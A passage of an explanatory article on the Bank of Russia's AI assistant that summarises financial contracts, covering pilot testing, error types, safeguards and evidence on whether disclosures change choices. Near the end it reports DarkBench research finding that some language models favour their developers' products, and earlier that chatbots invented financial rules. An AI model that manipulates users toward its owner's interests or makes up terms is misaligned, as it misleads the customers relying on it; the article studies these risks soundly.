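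In the "financial assistant for everyone", a cheap helper compares offers from different banks. The analysts think this could lead more people to switch banks and strengthen competition. It is also risky because a few intermediaries would hold a great many people's financial profiles, and users could get into the habit of relying on the algorithm.

The "closed club" is less attractive. Good help goes to people who can pay for a subscription and know how to set it up, while most people make do with a limited helper from their bank. The gap in knowledge between the well-off and everyone else then grows. Set against that, a free notice in every bank's app would at least raise the minimum. (The fourth scenario is a "return to the human".)

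### Accuracy, choices and control

The regulator, the banks and the cautious commentators could all accept an AI that explains contracts, but they disagree about what makes its explanations reliable. The Bank of Russia relies on verified prompts, while Matyushenkov and Temchenko expect mistakes and want people to keep checking. Sberbank's published figures cover how many customers use its assistant and how many questions it resolves, but somebody has to compare a notice with the contract to find out whether it is right.

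The Bank of Russia hopes customers who read the notice will make fewer bad choices. Matyushenkov thinks AI can encourage savers to compare banks and encourage borrowers to study their loan terms, but he sees a risk that both will become overconfident. VCIOM's analysts doubt that one bank's assistant can show people enough of the market. Banks have the most to lose if customers go elsewhere, and they control the screens where the notice will appear.

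The most awkward point is who controls the tool. Matyushenkov argues that a financial firm that builds AI into its services and offers personal recommendations must answer for the tool's quality and the accuracy of the information. This responsibility is fairly simple when the firm chooses the model and writes the instructions, as Sberbank presumably does for its own assistant. But under the Bank of Russia's plan, a commercial bank would show customers a notice produced from instructions the regulator had approved.

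## Can AI summarise a financial contract correctly?

To check a summary notice, someone has to read the contract, list the terms that matter and compare that list with the notice. The Bank of Russia had about a year to do this during the pilot, but Mamuta's public descriptions of the pilot are mostly about other things.

### What the pilot tested

The FinTech Association hosted the pilot from 2025. Participants built tools to write the summary notices, with a separate "track" for each of the assistant's first four products. The association had already run trials of Russian AI from Sber, Yandex Cloud, MTS and other companies in 2024, according to its report *Сценарии применения генеративного ИИ в финтехе* (2025).

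CNews reported that the pilot used six language models, including Alice AI and YandexGPT Pro from the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat from Sber. It is unclear whether all six were tested on the same contracts. If they were, the organisers can compare them directly and see which makes the fewest mistakes on, say, mortgages. If each firm chose a model and tried it on its own products, a good result might only mean that the firm's contracts were easy to summarise. The Bank of Russia has not said which of the six, if any, will generate the notices in 2027.

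Mamuta said in June 2026 that several thousand people, including ordinary users, had taken part in the testing, according to Ingela Vorobyova's *ЦБ в июле представит результаты теста ИИ-помощника* (2026) on the technology site Ferra.ru. In November he told RIA Novosti that the testers varied in age and level of education, ПРАЙМ reported. Testing a varied group is sensible, since a notice that only university graduates can follow would not help many of the people who need it.

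Mamuta described two of the pilot's several aims. The organisers wanted to check that people could understand the notices and access them easily, and that the system was technically ready to produce them. A notice can pass both checks and still be wrong. "If you withdraw early, you get 0.01% a year" and "If you withdraw early, you get 10% a year" are equally easy to read and to generate, and a tester who sees only the notice cannot tell which is true.

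The participants may well have checked accuracy too, since a large bank would be unlikely to agree to show its customers these notices before its lawyers had compared some of them with the contracts. Neither the Bank of Russia nor the association seems to have published the results of any such check.

Sources differ on the number of participants. On 13 November Mamuta spoke of the "10 largest players" in the financial market, according to ПРАЙМ, while later news reports called them ten banks. The association counts eleven companies. Kommersant, which carried the association's announcement in its company news, describes them as DOM.RF and ten leading firms. DOM.RF is a housing development institution with both banking and non-banking businesses, according to Sberbank's analysts' note *ДОМ.РФ* (2025). Mamuta may have left DOM.RF out of his ten.

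This doesn't establish what the other ten were. DOM.RF also owns a bank, which Interfax lists among the 12 systemically important ones, so there is no obvious reason to leave it out of a count of banks. As for the car insurance policies, either at least one of the "players" was an insurer, or a banking group brought in its own insurance company. The difference matters for accuracy because insurance contracts are probably the hardest of the four to summarise, and a result from one insurer's policies would be weak evidence about other insurers' policies.

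### The missing results

In June, Mamuta said the regulator would present the test results in early July. The clearest public statement of an outcome came from the association on 2 October. It said the pilot had confirmed its hypothesis that AI can produce a short notice containing all the key terms of a complex financial product and the points that need attention, CNews reported.

The organisers used the word "confirmed" to judge their own project. That would be fair if 999 notices in 1,000 were correct, but some people would also use the word if most of the notices looked usable. The association goes further and tells readers that someone with a notice need not fear missing important terms or exclusions. To support that promise, it would need to know how often the notices leave something out.

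As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how accurate the notices are, how well testers understood them or how the six models differed. On 13 November, Mamuta explained the Bank of Russia's confidence in the notices by saying they were "equidistant" from all the participants, so no firm would gain or suffer from them. Neutrality between firms doesn't show that the notices are accurate, because a model could treat all banks equally while overlooking the early withdrawal clause in every deposit contract.

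To judge the pilot, an outsider would need at least the following:

- the number of contracts the models read, by product and by firm, and how the organisers chose them;
- who decided what a correct notice should contain, and whether they did so before seeing the models' answers;
- how often each model left out a term, got a number wrong or invented something;
- what the testers had to do, and whether they did better with the notice than with the contract alone;
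- examples of notices that failed.

The Bank of Russia has asked others for much the same. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, consulted regulators and firms on a report about responsible use of AI. The Bank of Russia's *Response to Consultation* suggests that the report's case studies would be more useful with specific metrics or benchmarks for testing AI. It also notes that all the cases describe successes, and recommends adding some failures and the reasons for them. This is good advice, and it also applies to the pilot.

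Publication would not be unusual either. In February 2025 the Bank of Russia's consumer protection service, which Mamuta was heading in June 2026, published *Оценка потребителями договора потребительского кредита (займа)*, a report on a behavioural study of how consumers assess a loan contract. It includes a chapter on the study's design. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published *Money talks*, a research note with annexes on two pilots of its own. In one, its researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to write simplified definitions of financial terms for people with a lower reading age. Both models are long out of date, so the note is mainly useful here as an example of a regulator explaining how it did its research.

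### What the 57% figure measured

In September 2026 the technology company Saturn ran a different kind of test. It asked paid and free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini financial questions, many of them several times. The chatbots made a mistake in 57% of cases on average, according to Yana Lubnina's *«Миллионы людей уже доверяют ИИ денежные вопросы»* (2026) in Kommersant. This appears to be the test behind the Sky News report on bad pension advice.

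The chatbots miscalculated, ignored known changes in tax law and made up some rules. One invented a rule that let a graduate stop repaying a student loan after moving. Errors were more frequent when a question needed several calculations. Sostav's *ИИ не прошел проверку на финансовую грамотность* (2026) puts the error rate for complex calculations at 99%, though Kommersant's account suggests that only some of the models did so badly.

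None of this gives an error rate for summary notices, which mostly restate a contract given to the model. Saturn's questions were also about British rules, and as far as Kommersant's account shows, it did not test the Yandex models or GigaChat.

One part of the result probably still applies. If language models make mistakes on questions that involve several steps, an ordinary program should do any arithmetic in the notice, such as calculating the total interest on a deposit that pays two different rates.

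The accuracy of the notices also has to be measured in Russian and on Russian contracts. Several insurance terms look alike but mean very different things. For example, *strakhovaya summa* is the most the insurer will pay, while *strakhovaya premiya* is what the customer pays for the policy. A model that does well on English policies may also handle these terms correctly, but an English test can't show whether it does.

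### Leaving out, misstating and inventing

A summary can omit a term, misstate a number or add a term that is not in the contract. These errors harm customers differently, and a tester has to look for them in different ways.

A hypothetical car insurance policy covers a car for up to 2,000,000 roubles. The owner pays the first 30,000 roubles of any damage, an amount called the deductible. Each payment by the insurer reduces the cover left for the rest of the year. The policy does not cover towing.

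| Error | Line in the notice | What happens to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the shrinking cover | The insurer pays 600,000 for a repair. When thieves later take the car, the owner can get no more than 1,400,000 |
| Wrong number | "You pay the first 3,000 roubles" | For damage of 100,000, the owner expects 97,000 and gets 70,000 |
| Invention | "The policy includes a free tow truck" | The owner calls one after an accident and has to pay for it |

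A notice can also state a number correctly but describe it wrongly. Russian policies may have an "unconditional" deductible, which the insurer subtracts from every claim, or a "conditional" one, which no longer applies once the damage exceeds it. With a deductible of 30,000 and damage of 100,000, the insurer pays 70,000 in the unconditional case and the full 100,000 in the conditional one. In Russian, the two words differ only by a short prefix. A tester who checks only that "30,000" appears in both the policy and the notice would mark the notice as correct even if it named the wrong type of deductible.

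Invented terms are the easiest errors to catch, because a checker can look for the clause that supports each line of the notice. If there is none, the line is wrong. Customers will find some too, because people tend to complain when a firm refuses them something it seemed to promise.

Omissions are much harder to test for, because the tester has to read the whole contract and decide which terms are important. Two competent lawyers may disagree about this. A rule about driving abroad hardly matters to someone who never leaves Moscow but could ruin someone who drives to Kazakhstan every month. Customers won't notice a missing term if they haven't read it in the contract, so the Bank of Russia could receive few complaints about omissions during the six months of voluntary use even if they were the most common error.

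There is also a trade-off between omissions and length. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues released a collection of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts had marked 41 kinds of clause. To find 80% of the marked clauses, the best model had to flag so many passages that only 44% of them were relevant. Today's models are far better at interpreting text, but whoever writes the prompt still has to decide how cautious the model should be. If it includes everything that could conceivably matter, it will miss very little, but the notice may run to four pages.

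### Ten terms at 98%

A model that handles 98% of terms correctly can still put a wrong line in a customer's notice, and that error may cost the customer money.

Suppose a notice covers ten key terms. The model has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and a mistake in one term makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. So around 18 notices in every 100 would contain at least one error. Other combinations work out like this:

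| Accuracy per term | 5 key terms | 10 key terms | 20 key terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

*Share of notices with no errors, if errors are independent*

To get 99 notices in 100 completely right, the model would have to get each of the ten terms right about 99.9% of the time. If it got each term right 98% of the time and a bank issued a million notices, about 183,000 customers would receive a notice with a mistake.

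Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that receives a badly scanned contract, or the wrong version of it, may get several terms wrong at once. When errors cluster, fewer notices contain one. If all ten terms are wrong in the same 2% of notices, the other 98% are fully correct. If no notice has more than one error, the errors are spread across 20% of notices and only 80% are correct. The true share for ten terms at 98% accuracy each must lie between these limits, so 82% is close to the worst case and the real result could be much better.

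Errors can also cluster by product, which is more worrying. If the model misreads a clause in one bank's credit card agreement, every customer with that card may receive the same error in their summaries. Average accuracy across all banks could still be high, so the pilot would need to report figures for each product and firm as well as the average.

Some errors also matter more than others. An incorrect branch telephone number and an incorrect mortgage rate each count as one error, but only the incorrect rate could contribute to a customer losing their flat. A sensible test would report results separately for the few terms that can cost a customer a lot of money, and set a much stricter error limit for them.

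Without the assistant, customers seldom understand everything in a contract. Someone who signs without reading may know little beyond the rate and the monthly payment, so a notice that gets nine terms out of ten right would teach them a great deal. But the wrong term could still leave them worse off if they had planned to ask the bank about it and didn't because the notice seemed to answer the question. An accuracy rate doesn't measure how often that happens, because it depends on what people do with the notice.

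### How many notices someone would have to check

Reviewers can measure accuracy without an enormous study. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for tests that find no errors. Three divided by the number of items checked is roughly the highest error rate compatible with the result, at the 95% confidence level. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen notices and find no errors, they can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of all such notices contain one. To get below 0.1%, they would need to check 3,000 and find no errors.

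Reviewers would check 1,200 notices, 300 for each of the four products. If each check took an hour, the work would take one person about 30 weeks, or a team of eight less than a month. The same contracts could be used to test several models, so the reviewers would need to list the correct terms only once. This is a modest amount of work for a project that lasted a year and involved some of the country's largest financial firms.

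The sample would need typical contracts and some difficult ones, such as policies with many exclusions, deposits with several rates, and loan agreements that refer to a separate price list. The reviewers should also run the same contract through the model more than once, because a language model can word its answer differently each time, and occasionally the content changes too. If the model left a clause out of one notice in ten, the customers who received those notices wouldn't see it.

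A good result may not hold after the developer replaces the model with a newer version, because the same prompt can then produce a different notice. The new version will usually be better overall but may be worse at summarising some clauses. The regulator could keep a set of test contracts with agreed answers and require every new version to pass before customers see its notices. It would have to keep some of the contracts secret, because developers could otherwise tune a model to do well on them.

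### Safeguards against a wrong notice

The Bank of Russia has publicly mentioned one technical safeguard for the assistant, the verified prompt. A fixed prompt that includes a question about early withdrawal makes the model much less likely to skip the topic, and two customers with the same contract should get similar notices. The regulator can also correct a badly worded question once for everyone. But even with a clearly worded question about the deductible, the model may confuse a conditional deductible with an unconditional one.

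Sellers could also exploit a fixed prompt, because they write the contracts. A firm that has the prompt and the model could reword an awkward clause until the notice no longer mentions it. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but lawyers and marketing departments already choose their words carefully for human readers. The regulator could test for this weakness by taking a clause that the model reports correctly, rewording it in several ways without changing its legal meaning, and checking that the notice still mentions it.

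Required fields would prevent many omissions. The notice would have a field for each important item, such as the rate after the first two months or the reasons an insurer can refuse to pay, and the software would not release the notice while any field was empty. The form must allow the answer "not stated in the contract", because a model that has to fill in every field may make something up. It also needs an open field for unusual terms, or it would be no different from the product passport that banks already have.

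Linking each line of the summary to its clause lets both people and software check it. If the model has to copy the exact words it relied on, a simple program can confirm that those words are in the contract. This check would catch the invented tow truck, unless the model cited an unrelated clause for it. But it would not detect an incorrect summary of a genuine quotation.

The most useful way to check numbers is probably to compare them with the bank's own product data. If the notice gives a mortgage rate of 12% and the database has 21%, the software can hold the notice back. If the database is wrong, the bank has still found an error it needs to fix. This check works better for deposits than for car insurance, whose exclusions are often not in any database.

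The pilot used six models, which suggests another option, though nobody seems to have proposed it publicly. Two models could read each contract separately, and a person could check any term on which they disagreed. If each model were wrong on 2% of terms and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.04%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both models are likely to misread the same confusing clauses. The checking would also be expensive. With ten terms per notice, at least one of the models would make a mistake in about a third of notices, and a person would have to look at most of those. A bank could afford that for a few dozen standard forms but hardly for a million individual contracts.

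| Safeguard | Errors it is best at catching | What it can miss | Has the Bank of Russia mentioned it for the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified prompts | Omission of terms the prompt asks about | Misread clauses, unexpected terms | Yes |
| Required fields | Omission of listed terms | Terms nobody thought to list | Apparently not |
| Links to clauses | Inventions | Omissions, misunderstood quotations | Apparently not |
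| Comparison with product data | Wrong numbers | Exclusions and other terms in prose | Apparently not |
| Second model | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both make | Apparently not |

"Apparently not" may be too harsh an answer on required fields and clause links. The prompts are not public, and they could already tell the model to fill in a fixed list and cite a clause for each item. Mamuta was giving journalists brief answers and had no particular reason to go into such detail.

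In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank of Russia names AI hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) as a risk that can lead to incorrect conclusions. It recommends that firms label AI-generated material where customers could be harmed or where the use of AI is not obvious. It also recommends that specialists in complaints and consumer protection take part in independent reviews of a firm's AI, and it wants employees to be able to take over a task when the AI is temporarily unavailable.

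These proposals are for financial firms in general. The Bank of Russia has not said that it will apply them to the assistant, but they would suit it well. People who handle complaints know which clauses customers misunderstand, so they would be good at deciding what a correct notice must contain. Employees could also take over when a notice fails one of the automatic checks. The software would then have to withhold the notice and tell the customer that a person needs to look at the contract first. Customers may not welcome this in an app built to open a deposit in two minutes.

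## Does a short summary change what people choose?

Suppose 100 customers receive an accurate summary notice, 60 read it, 80% of those readers understand the term that matters to them, and 10% of those who understand it choose differently. The notice would then change about five decisions. If better wording raised understanding to 95%, it would change about six. If understanding stayed at 80% but an easier way to act on the notice raised the share who choose differently to 20%, it would change almost ten.

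These percentages are illustrative, but researchers have measured reading, understanding and acting in trials with customers of financial firms. The results suggest that a well-designed text can greatly improve understanding but have little effect on what people choose.

### Do people read it?

Under 1% of people click to see the full text of a contract online, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. A short notice should get more readers, but how many more depends on where people come across it.

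The best evidence comes from savings accounts. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) describes five trials, run with the FCA, involving 124,000 customers of British financial institutions. The customers' accounts paid low rates or were about to. The researchers chose at random who would get extra information or reminders. In most of the trials, customers could move to an account at the same institution that differed only in paying more interest. Switching took about 15 minutes, and the average gain was £123 in the first year.

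After two of the trials, interviewers telephoned some of the customers. About 40% did not remember the statement or letter. Of those who did, 60% in one trial had only skimmed it or had not read past the first page. The figure was 75% in the other trial, where the better rates were in a box on the back page. So only about 15% of the people interviewed in that trial remembered the letter and had read beyond its first page with any care. The true share may be lower, because only about one in ten of the people contacted agreed to an interview, and they were probably more attentive than the rest.

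A notice that fills a phone screen is harder to miss than a box on the back of a letter, but people can scroll past it in a second, as many have done with similar notices for years.

### Do they understand it?

In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested a new form on 819 recent mortgage customers in the United States. Half used the forms then in force, and half used a three-page prototype with all the main costs on the first page. Everyone answered questions about two hypothetical loans. On average, customers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the old forms and 80% with the new one. The gain was 22 percentage points for complicated loans and 16 points for simple ones.

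The prototype made some terms much clearer. With the old forms, 74% of people failed to notice that the loan included charges for optional credit insurance, compared with 30% using the prototype. But with either form, 30% missed a large balloon payment (a lump sum owed on top of the regular instalments), even though the prototype highlighted it. If the Bank of Russia judged its notices by an average score, it could miss a similar failure on one expensive term.

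The participants answered test questions with no home at stake and no distractions. The question closest to a real choice was which of two loans was cheaper. About 63% answered correctly with the old forms and 76% with the new one, but they did not have to take either loan.

There appears to be no comparable trial of a short summary of a car insurance policy. The nearest research is on home insurance. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2025) found that people often read only part of a policy or misinterpreted it, especially when a clause granted broad cover and a later exclusion removed some of it. A notice could put the exclusion beside the cover it limits, so there is good reason to expect it to help with comprehensive car insurance, even without a trial.

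### Do they act on it?

In the British savings trials, customers counted as switching if they changed, closed or emptied their account. The sample sizes below are from *The Effectiveness of Financial Disclosure in the United Kingdom*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

| What customers received | Customers in the trial | Switching in the comparison group | Added by the treatment |
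|---|---|---|---|
| A box on the front page of the annual statement | 62,000 | 2.6% | 1.9 points |
| Better rates on the back page of a letter about a rate cut | 13,000 | 7.7% | No detectable effect |
| A pre-filled switching form and a prepaid envelope | 4,000 | 3% | 9 points |
| An email or text reminder about a rate cut | 15,000 | 40% | 4.7 points |
| A text reminder, with no better account at the same institution | 30,000 | 6% | 1.6 points |

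The pre-filled form had by far the largest effect relative to the comparison group. Everyone in that trial received a letter showing the better rates, so the form and envelope alone raised switching by nine percentage points. But 88% of the people who only had to sign the form and post it did not switch.

In the front-page trial, a general suggestion to shop around raised switching by 0.9 percentage points, while naming the best rate at the same institution raised it by 2.9 points. Adding competitors' rates reduced the effect to 1.8 points. Adams and colleagues think this fits the idea that too many options put people off.

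Credit card borrowers in Mexico responded even less. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, sampled 167,190 cards held by a large bank's riskier customers and sent some of the cardholders, chosen at random, one of seven messages. The cards charged about 44% a year, and in a survey only 3% of cardholders said they knew their exact rate. Telling people their own rate had no effect on their debt, late payments or account closures. A warning against overconfidence about repayment reduced debt by about 0.7%, or roughly 125 pesos on an average balance of 17,800. Any effects lasted a month or two.

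Two of the messages compared the customer's risk with that of similar people. The "high risk" version reduced late payments by 8.2% of their average level, while the "low risk" version increased them by 7.6%. A notice from the assistant with few warnings may also reassure people, including some who ought to worry.

At least one redesigned disclosure reduced expensive borrowing, so Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, is too sweeping when it calls the record of American lending disclosure laws "half a century of failure". Jotwell also uses the Mexican trial to question short disclosures informed by psychology.

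*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009) describes a trial at an American chain of payday lenders. These firms make small loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday, and many people renew them repeatedly. The trial covered 1,441 borrowers at 77 shops, according to J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*. The researchers varied the information printed on the envelopes of cash that staff gave to borrowers.

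One envelope showed payday borrowers how the fees on a $300 loan add up, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. Over about four months, people who received this envelope were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow from the lender in later pay cycles, a fall of 11%. The effect is modest given the borrowers' financial problems, but large for a message printed on an envelope. Bertrand and Morse are undecided about whether better disclosure is enough to "remedy" payday borrowing.

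*Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, notes that the trial held the lender's behaviour fixed. A lender that had to use these envelopes permanently could change its fees or sales talk in response. Russian banks could do the same once they see which lines of the notice drive customers away.

### Timing, money and effort

The payday loan envelope reached people after they had signed, but they would face the same decision again in a couple of weeks. In the British reminder trial, emails sent in the last two weeks before a rate cut worked best, although switching a few weeks earlier or later made almost no difference to the interest a customer earned. The Mexican messages arrived in envelopes that looked like ordinary monthly statements, when no particular decision was due.

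The evidence for stating a concrete sum is more mixed. It seems to have helped payday borrowers, who tended to see each $45 fee as a small expense. The envelope that showed costs in dollars cut average borrowing by $55 per pay cycle, while one that compared annual rates cut it by $38. In Britain, two versions of the back-page box used the customer's own balance to show the gain in pounds, but neither had an effect, perhaps because many customers never turned the page.

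Ease of acting has the clearest support because the British researchers tested the pre-filled form separately from the information. Not taking another payday loan also requires no paperwork, though it may be very hard for other reasons. In Mexico, a cardholder who disliked a 44% rate had to pay off the balance or find another bank willing to accept a risky customer.

### On the screen before the signature

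A notice shown just before signing would reach customers while they are thinking about the product and can still refuse it. They would also be in a better position than the British savers, who kept a poor account if they did nothing, because a customer who does nothing on the last screen has not yet taken the product.

But many people have already made up their minds by then. Someone buying a flat may have paid the seller a deposit and agreed a moving date, so a mortgage notice on the day of signing probably comes too late for them to switch banks. Someone buying car insurance is less committed, but may not want to start again if they need to drive home from the dealer. A bank deposit is the easiest to abandon, since the money can stay where it is a little longer.

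The assistant would not name a better contract, so its notice resembles a British message that told people to shop around. That message raised the switching rate by less than one percentage point.

The notice could have more effect on decisions that customers can make without leaving the screen, such as whether to buy optional insurance on a loan that doesn't depend on it. The American mortgage form showed that clearer text can make many more people notice such a charge. If the notice gave the insurance's total price in roubles beside a button to remove it, customers could act immediately. A "decide tomorrow" button that saved the application would also be useful, particularly for deposits. The Bank of Russia has not mentioned either feature.

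### What people do with AI explanations

In May 2025 the FCA published an experiment in which 9,305 British adults chose a savings account for an imaginary saver. One group read questions and answers written by people. Another could open a chatbot whose replies a language model had written in advance and researchers had checked. A third had both.

Of the people given the ordinary text, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference, but the share was 12 points lower among people given only the chatbot. Their comprehension of the account information was only two points below the 85% achieved with the text. People could answer most questions about savings accounts and still choose the wrong one about half the time, so a regulator that tested only comprehension would have thought the chatbot nearly as good as the text.

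The chatbot-only group did poorly partly because about a quarter of them never opened the chatbot. The summary notice should avoid this problem if it appears automatically. But even among people who opened the chatbot and clicked at least one follow-up question, only about 40% chose correctly. The FCA suspects that the larger blocks of text may have made the chatbot less useful, but the FCA changed the wording and layout together and can't separate their effects. The chatbot also offered only three fixed follow-up questions, and a current model answering freely might do much better.

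People who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions, so asking customers whether they like the notice would be a poor way to evaluate it. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), an American experiment with 285 participants, has the same limitation because it measures how people rate advice and whether they intend to rely on it, but not what they then choose.

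The laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) gives more direct reason to worry about misplaced trust. Participants got investment advice from language models. A model that tailored its advice led to better decisions, but participants could not tell it from one that didn't. They also trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. Investment advice is a harder task than summarising a contract, but the finding is still a reason to keep the tone of the notice restrained.

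*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study outside finance, found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers whether those answers were right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time if they saw only its explanation, 23.1% if they saw the explanation and links to sources, and 31.8% if they saw only the links. This supports keeping each line of the notice short and putting a link to the clause beside it, although even participants who saw only links got more than two thirds of these answers wrong.

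Survey data on actual use are somewhat more reassuring. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British consumers, 17% of those who had recently shopped for or used a financial product had used AI to help. Most of them had asked it to summarise or explain something. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. These answers are self-reported, and most of these users had sought out AI help, so a customer who gets a notice without asking may check less.

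None of these experiments shows whether an AI summary makes people skip the contract. If fewer than 1% open it anyway, a summary can't reduce reading by much. The notice could more easily replace a question to the clerk or a call to a relative who works in a bank. The FCA raised a similar concern, that AI could lead people to seek advice less often, but did not test it. Links to clauses might increase reading, since participants in the study of sources spent longer on a question when they had links, particularly if the AI was wrong.

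### A notice about the customer's own contract

Supporters of the assistant can reply that most of this evidence comes from standard texts. The payday envelope described a typical $300 loan, whatever loan the borrower had just taken out, and the American mortgage form had the same headings for everybody. A language model could tell a particular driver that the policy excludes the cousin who borrows the car at weekends, if it had information about the cousin. The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) argues more broadly that new technology can help consumers understand complicated contract terms.

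Adams and colleagues cite research on health insurance in which individual comparisons of providers' products affected people's choices. The larger gains for complicated mortgages also suggest that the British savings trials could understate the effect a notice would have for insurance. An easy-access savings account has hardly any small print, so a better explanation could add little.

However, personal information failed in two of the trials. The British back-page box showed customers their own balance, and the Mexican message gave cardholders their own interest rate. These failures show that personal details can't make up for poor placement, but they don't prove that such details are useless, because many people probably never took in either message. The argument also works only if the assistant reads individual contracts, which the Bank of Russia has not confirmed.

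So older trials may well understate the effect of a specific, prominent notice. Any estimate of how much is a guess until someone tests such a notice in a trial.

### What six months of voluntary use should measure

The Bank of Russia could run that trial during the voluntary period. Each participating bank should choose at random which customers see the notice, so that the rest serve as a comparison group. Comparing banks that offer the notice with banks that don't would be misleading, because banks with simple terms have more reason to join. In branches, where staff could easily mix customers up, the bank could switch the notice on and off by day, as Bertrand and Morse did with their envelopes.

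Some people will object to withholding a useful notice from half the customers. Giving it to half of them from January and the rest from April would partly address this objection. Customers who signed without it in the first three months would remain a valid comparison group for years.

The groups must be large enough to reveal small effects. If 10% of customers normally abandon a deposit application on the last screen, a bank needs about 1,800 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise to 11%, it needs about 15,000. A large bank could probably recruit that many customers fairly quickly for deposits and credit cards, but a small insurer might not.

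| What to measure | How | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Time on the screen and clicks on clause links | An open screen doesn't prove that anyone is reading |
| Comprehension | Questions a few days later about the customer's own contract, put to both groups | People who agree to answer may be more careful than average |
| Cancellations | Applications abandoned before signing, and products cancelled soon afterwards | Some people may give up a product that suited them |
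| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 contracts, sorted by subject | Better-informed customers may complain more |
| Costs paid | Roubles lost to fees, penalties and early withdrawal | Many costs arise after the six months end |

The pilot checked whether people could understand the notices. A comprehension test should now measure whether they understand the contract, with a question such as "How much interest will you receive if you close this deposit after five months?"

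Cancellations need the most careful interpretation. The notice has worked if a driver rejects a policy with bad exclusions and buys a better one, but it may have done harm if the driver gives up and leaves the car uninsured. One bank's records can't distinguish these cases. For loans, credit bureau data would help, and the Mexican researchers used it to look at customers' borrowing elsewhere. For deposits and insurance, the trial would probably need a follow-up survey.

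The costs people pay are the outcome closest to what the Bank of Russia wants to improve. In the earlier invented example, the saver lost almost 60,000 roubles in interest by withdrawing early. If the notice works, such losses should be smaller on average among the customers who saw it, whether they chose another deposit or waited a month. The researchers should include everyone the bank assigned to see the notice, including people who ignored it, because an analysis of readers alone would mostly compare careful customers with careless ones.

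Many of these costs will come after the six months end. The regulator could make a decision in summer 2027 based on the early results, provided that banks keep a record of who saw the notice and continue comparing the two groups' costs for at least another year or two.

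## Who controls the assistant, and who answers for its mistakes?

A trial could show whether the notice helps customers, but banks will also want to know whether it helps their competitors. Mamuta says the notices are "equidistant" from all participants, so no firm gains an advantage or faces discrimination. He called the assistant "absolutely neutral", ПРАЙМ reported.

A common prompt prevents a bank from telling the model to begin with the cashback and leave the fees until last, as it could if it wrote its own. But Mamuta was describing neutrality between firms. A notice that played down the drawbacks of every bank's products equally would be neutral in his sense and do little for customers. Even neutrality between firms depends on who chooses the model, writes the prompts, selects the contract text the model receives, and decides where and when the customer sees the result.

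### Who decides each part

The Bank of Russia has not announced which model the assistant will use. The pilot used six, and CNews names three of them. One is GigaChat, from Sberbank's group, which also sells all four of the financial products the assistant will cover first. The other two are part of Yandex AI Studio, and Yandex also owns a bank. MTS, which supplied AI for trials that the FinTech Association hosted in 2024, owns one too. It may be hard to find a large Russian supplier with no banking business.

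Who owns the model matters even if it never distorts a notice. If banks send individual contracts to a supplier's servers, a competitor's group could handle the rates and sums that their customers agreed to. The supplier could also raise its price, or replace the model at a time that suits its own bank. In the Bank of Russia's 2025 survey, 13% of firms rated the risk of depending on AI suppliers as high, according to its reply to the Financial Stability Board.

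It is also unclear who would run the system. Mamuta has said where customers will see the notice, but not whose computers will produce it. If each bank runs the model on its own servers, customer data stays inside the bank, but the regulator has to trust the bank not to alter the set-up. A single shared service would be harder for a bank to tamper with, but its operator would receive customers' contracts from the whole market.

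The Bank of Russia verifies the prompts but has not said who writes them. The pilot's participants may well have helped, since they know the products best. Smaller banks outside the pilot presumably had less say.

The same prompt can favour one firm over another without anyone intending it. Suppose one credit card costs 3,000 roubles a year and has free cash withdrawals. Another has no annual fee but charges 3.9% plus 390 roubles for each withdrawal, or 2,340 roubles on 50,000. Someone who withdraws 50,000 roubles twice a year pays 3,000 roubles for the first card and 4,680 for the second. If the prompt covers annual fees but not cash withdrawals, the second card will look free, and the bank with the more expensive card will gain even though both banks used the same approved words.

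The seller supplies the contract text. A bank that keeps its fees in a separate price list could therefore get a more favorable notice than a bank that prints them in the contract, because the model wasn't given the list. The regulator could require a fixed set of documents for each product. The software could also record a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of every file the model processed and check that the customer is signing the same files.

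The seller also controls the screen where the notice appears. Unless the promised letter to banks and insurers specifies where and when to show the notice, one bank can show it before the customer applies and another can put it behind a link after the customer signs. Both would be offering the assistant, but the second would probably lose fewer sales.

Of the four parts, then, the Bank of Russia has publicly claimed control of one. The letter may cover the others.

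### Would a model favour its owner?

Researchers have found that language models can favour the companies behind them, though mostly in tasks where the model recommends something. *DarkBench* (Esben Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour. One of its six categories was "brand bias", such as rating the developer's own chatbot above its competitors, and some models favoured their developers' products.

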